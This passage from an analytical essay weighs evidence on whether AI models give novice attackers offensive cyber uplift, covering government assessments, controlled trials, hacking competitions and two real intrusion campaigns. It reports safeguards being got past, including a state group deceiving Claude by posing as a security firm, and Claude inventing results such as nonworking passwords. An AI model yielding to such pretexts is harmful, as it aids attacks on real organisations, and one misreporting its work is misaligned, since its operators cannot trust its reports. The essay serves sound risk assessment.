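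The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC did not think the result proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. The NCSC expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

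This seems a fair reading, and it should worry small organisations more than large ones. A less-resourced attacker who will accept any victim can avoid organisations with well-run security teams. Many networks are worse built than Zero Energy and have nobody monitoring them at night.

### Who can get a model that does this?

At the median cost of $168 per intrusion, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, so running costs would stop hardly anyone. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the public can't buy them in that form.

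Less-resourced attackers can buy access to the versions with safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to software developers. In tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is also stricter with accounts OpenAI considers risky. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with even tighter limits. OpenAI keeps a more permissive version for security professionals it has vetted, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI continues to monitor them.

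Refusal rates do not directly measure protection against a whole attack. An intrusion takes a long series of actions, so one answer that gets past the safeguards may achieve little, but a persistent user can try again. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For requests about biological weapons, this took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. AISI expected a novice to need far longer, but it also found that safeguards had improved less outside biology.

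Safeguards therefore put back some of the skill requirement that the model had removed, because a novice who relies on the model to attack a network would need to know how to defeat the safeguards. A criminal group with one capable member, or a small state that can pay people to work on the problem, is better placed to do that.

This is also why a low running cost helps a poor attacker only after they have access. Suppose that getting usable access costs *A* once, that each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attacker breaks into *n* victims. Then:

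average cost per victim = *A*/*n* + *c*/*p*

If *c*/*p* is $168 and *A* is an invented $20,000, one victim would cost $20,168, while 100 victims would cost $368 each. A gang that attacks many companies can spread the cost of access across them, but a lone novice with one target must pay all of it. If the novice cannot get access at any price, the $168 is irrelevant.

Open-weight models are harder to control, because users can remove the safeguards, the developer can't see how people use them, and nobody can withdraw the copies later. They also cost less to run. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

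However, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested by July 2026, typically stalled after step 11 of the 32, and V4-Pro did worse. In the formula, open weights make *A* small, but *p* was still very low for a long attack, so cheap runs did not make a successful intrusion cheap. For a less-resourced attacker in mid-2026, open-weight models were more useful for small, separate jobs.

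How long that will last depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and a model from November 2025 on the ranges. That is a lag of 4 months on short tasks and 7 months on the ranges, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months. The lag on the ranges is more relevant to intrusions, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges.

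If the same lag of 4 to 7 months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. Its 2025 assessment had already judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into systems. The dates are uncertain because AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July measurement whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Until one does, defenders have some months to find and fix their own flaws with the best closed models, while most less-resourced attackers can't freely use those models to exploit those flaws.

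## Who gained more when people were tested with AI, novices or experts?

In addition to testing models alone, AISI commissioned RAND to test what people could do with them, in a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through an attack from start to finish. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some participants were novices and others were technical people, a few of whom had a background in security. Half, chosen at random, could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rest had no AI. The two halves should therefore have been similar in skill and motivation, which makes the trial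 better evidence than a competition in which people choose whether to use AI.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

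Taken at face value, novices gained more in both completion and speed. But most of the completion results, and the difference in speed, were statistically insignificant, which means that gaps this large could easily have come up by chance even if AI made no difference. That isn't the same as showing that AI made no difference. A partly invented example gives an idea of how much a trial of this size leaves open. Suppose 78 of the participants were novices, half of them with AI, and that 30% finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gains that fit the data, would be:

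gain ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = 18 ± 21 points

AI might have done nothing for novices, or it might have more than doubled their success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain, RAND would have needed about 110 novices with AI and 110 without, more people than it had in the whole trial.

Comparing the two skill groups is harder still, because each group's gain is uncertain. If the groups were about the same size, the 13-point difference between their gains (18 and 5 points) would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The trial therefore can't show whether novices or technical people gained more.

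The trial provides stronger evidence about the harder chains. If none of the 78 people with AI had finished one, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4%, and two successes would raise that limit only to about 9%. The trial therefore nearly rules out that 2025 chatbots let ordinary users carry out a difficult attack in a day.

The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished. Novices who finish without AI are probably the most able ones, while AI may help some weaker and slower people finish. If so, comparing finishers with and without AI would understate how much time AI saved.

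AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every step. Help at the start can raise the completion rate even if AI adds nothing later. For example, if 40% of novices get past the first step and half of those finish, the completion rate is 20%. If 76% got past the first step and half of those still finished, it would be 38%. Early help raises completion only if novices can do the later steps, which they evidently couldn't on the harder chains.

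Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much commercial chatbots helped people with safeguards on. An equally capable model without safeguards might have helped more.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues retested the challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as part of an assessment of what AI could do by April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to work around hung processes.

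Sperisen and colleagues concluded that non-experts can now complete these challenges. Part of this claim rests on good evidence, because the earlier trial showed that novices almost never finished the harder chains without AI. Their success rate without AI, one of the two terms in the uplift formula, is therefore close to zero. The other term, novices' success rate with the agent, is an assumption, because RAND tested no novices with Claude Code. The people running the agent already knew the challenges and could tell when a process was stuck. Novices would also have to install the agent, though Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that.

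The times and costs may also be slightly too low, because in at least one run a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues also see this as a danger, because an agent could build on an old break-in that the victim never fully cleaned up.

For these particular tasks, I would be surprised if the result depended on who typed the prompts.

Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But it is less certain that the challenge results apply to real systems, because nobody was defending the machines in the challenges.

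The follow-up doesn't show that novices gain more than technical people, either. Technical participants had also failed the harder chains, so an agent that solves all of them would help both groups about equally.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how one of its two authors, a novice, spent almost a year learning to solve hacking puzzles with an open-source agent framework. She reported that the framework made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure, which resembles RAND's onboarding effect. But she was a computer science student with about six years' experience running and engineering systems, and a single person's results can't show how most novices would do.

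### Teams with and without AI

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, has data on far more people. In its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025, teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one. The AI-assisted teams used agents under human supervision. About 73% of them solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

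The detailed results are mixed, although Hack The Box's own summary, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, suggests that experts gained most. It credits AI with 1.4 times the output across all teams and up to 4.1 times for elite teams.

| AI-assisted teams compared with human-only teams | All teams | Elite teams |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of solving challenges | 3.2 times as high | 1.69 times as high |
| Speed on solved challenges | Slightly slower | 3 to 4 times as fast |

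The 4.1 figure seems to measure speed, because the company also says that elite AI-assisted teams were 312% faster, which is 4.12 times as fast. It can't mean that they solved four times as many challenges, because the best AI-assisted team solved 32 of the 36 and the best human-only team solved them all. The overall figure of 1.4 is hard to reconcile with a solve rate 3.2 times as high.

AI-assisted teams had a larger advantage in challenges solved across the whole field than among the top teams, but their speed advantage was larger among the top teams. This would be expected if AI helped weaker teams solve challenges they otherwise couldn't and helped stronger teams work faster. However, Hack The Box found that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in loops. The AI advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, and AI-assisted teams solved none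 of the three challenges they found hardest.

However, the teams chose whether to enter with AI. Setting up an agent for a competition takes some effort, so the AI group probably had fewer casual entrants. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Some of the 3.2-fold advantage may come from this difference in who entered. The elite figures are also based on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is only six. And if the tiers reflect where teams finished, a team of novices with an excellent agent would count as elite.

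In a later Hack The Box competition, higher-ranked teams were more likely to have an AI agent. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had one, as did 33 of the top 100, which works out to 68% of the top 25 but only 21% of the next 75. Agents may have improved these teams' results, or strong teams may have been more likely to adopt agents. The company's researchers acknowledged that their findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better", according to Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. They also concluded that AI is most valuable when people who understand the problem direct it. That may be right, but Hack The Box has an interest in that conclusion because it trains such people.

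### Does an agent replace the user's skill?

The switch from a chatbot to an agent may explain why people struggled in RAND's 2025 study and the agent did not in its 2026 study. A chatbot user has to ask good questions, run the commands and notice mistakes, so the result depends on the user's skill. An agent does much of this itself. But RAND also changed the model, and the newer model might have done better in a chat window too.

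Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, come closer to separating the two. They studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Participants had a chat assistant that ran three Claude models, and the researchers tested four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models. The best agent, a proprietary one running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and $95 in model fees. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, enough for third.

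The chat logs help explain why the agents did so well. Participants had said they would work through problems with the AI, but most often they pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran whatever command it suggested and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer. Agents run commands and read the output themselves, so they don't need a person to do this.

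Skilled users contributed more by telling the assistant what they suspected and picking out the error messages and results that mattered. Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. Inexperienced AI users received 91% of the refusals, sometimes because of how they had worded a harmless request.

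In Tang and colleagues' study, 91% of people with low hacking expertise but high AI expertise solved more than one challenge, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise solved at most one. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised hacking. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much AI helped anyone.

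One participant with no hacking experience avoided the usual problem by asking the assistant for explanations and using them in the next request. This person finished second among the complete beginners and reported solving several challenges that would have been out of reach without the assistant. This self-reported skill uplift took persistence that most beginners did not show.

The agent's advantage depended on a capable model and on the scaffold. The four agents solved an average of 15% of the challenges with Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three models, and 49% with Sonnet 4.5. Using Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code solved 11 of the 17 challenges, while the agent from the Cybench study solved three. Cybench's agent was built for hacking puzzles, but Claude Code is an ordinary programming product that novices can install, so they would not need a specialist's scaffold to get most of the benefit.

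Experts could still improve on the best agent. Its developers solved two of the five challenges it had failed by guiding it, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, until a person with relevant experience told it to study the code instead. A novice might not have known to suggest that. However, these were 2025 models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes newer models beating AISI's most difficult range, so experts may now have less to add.

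Two findings fit the explanation less well. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more from chatbots than technical people did, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots reward skill. The difference may be chance, or technical participants may have had less room to improve on the easiest chain. The other finding is from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. It found no significant difference between people who used only chat and people who used only agentic coding tools. An attacker's technical skill correlated at just 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

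That is weak evidence against the explanation. The score reflects how worrying an account's activity was, including its possible impact, not whether an attack succeeded. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which leaves few for comparison. Overall, the competition supports the idea that an agent replaces much of the routine skill a chatbot user needs, but not the judgement needed when the agent gets stuck.

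### Two real attackers

Real attackers face defenders and unhelpful conditions that the competitions lacked. In early 2026, Amazon's security staff investigated a Russian-speaking person or small group that had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Firewalls control the traffic entering a company's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium.

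The attacker got into firewalls that had weak passwords, no second login check, and management pages open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the tools, which together looked like the work of a well-resourced team. The attacker then got deep into several organisations' networks and targeted their backups, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

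The attacker usually failed against anything harder. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions changed or fix an exploit that failed, and moved on to easier victims. AI therefore let the attacker operate at a much larger scale, and probably made the attacker somewhat better at writing tools, but did not give the attacker the ability to break into well-protected networks. Low-skill users in the university competition similarly did badly once the AI's first suggestions stopped working.

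The second attacker had much more to start with. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group built a framework around Claude Code that carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude ran for one to four hours and its operator worked for two to ten minutes.

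If staff time had been the group's only limit, it could have run five to ten times as many operations with people doing 10 to 20% of the work. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check what it reported. They also had to get past its safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security companies. Most of their hacking tools were free and publicly available, so the gain came largely from getting the AI to run many of them at once, which mainly helped a professional group like this work faster.

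Anthropic suggested at the time that less experienced groups might soon be able to do the same. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar methods among criminals, political activists and lone individuals by September 2026. Publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of what the Chinese group had to build. But Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse".

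That is one reason incident reports can't show how often AI makes an attacker successful. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many people tried, including those who gave up or whom nobody noticed. Amazon learned so much about the firewall attacker because the attacker had left plans and stolen data on a publicly accessible server, and a more careful criminal might never have appeared in a report. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Even for the espionage campaign, where the numbers of targets and successes are roughly known, we don't know what the same group would have achieved without AI.
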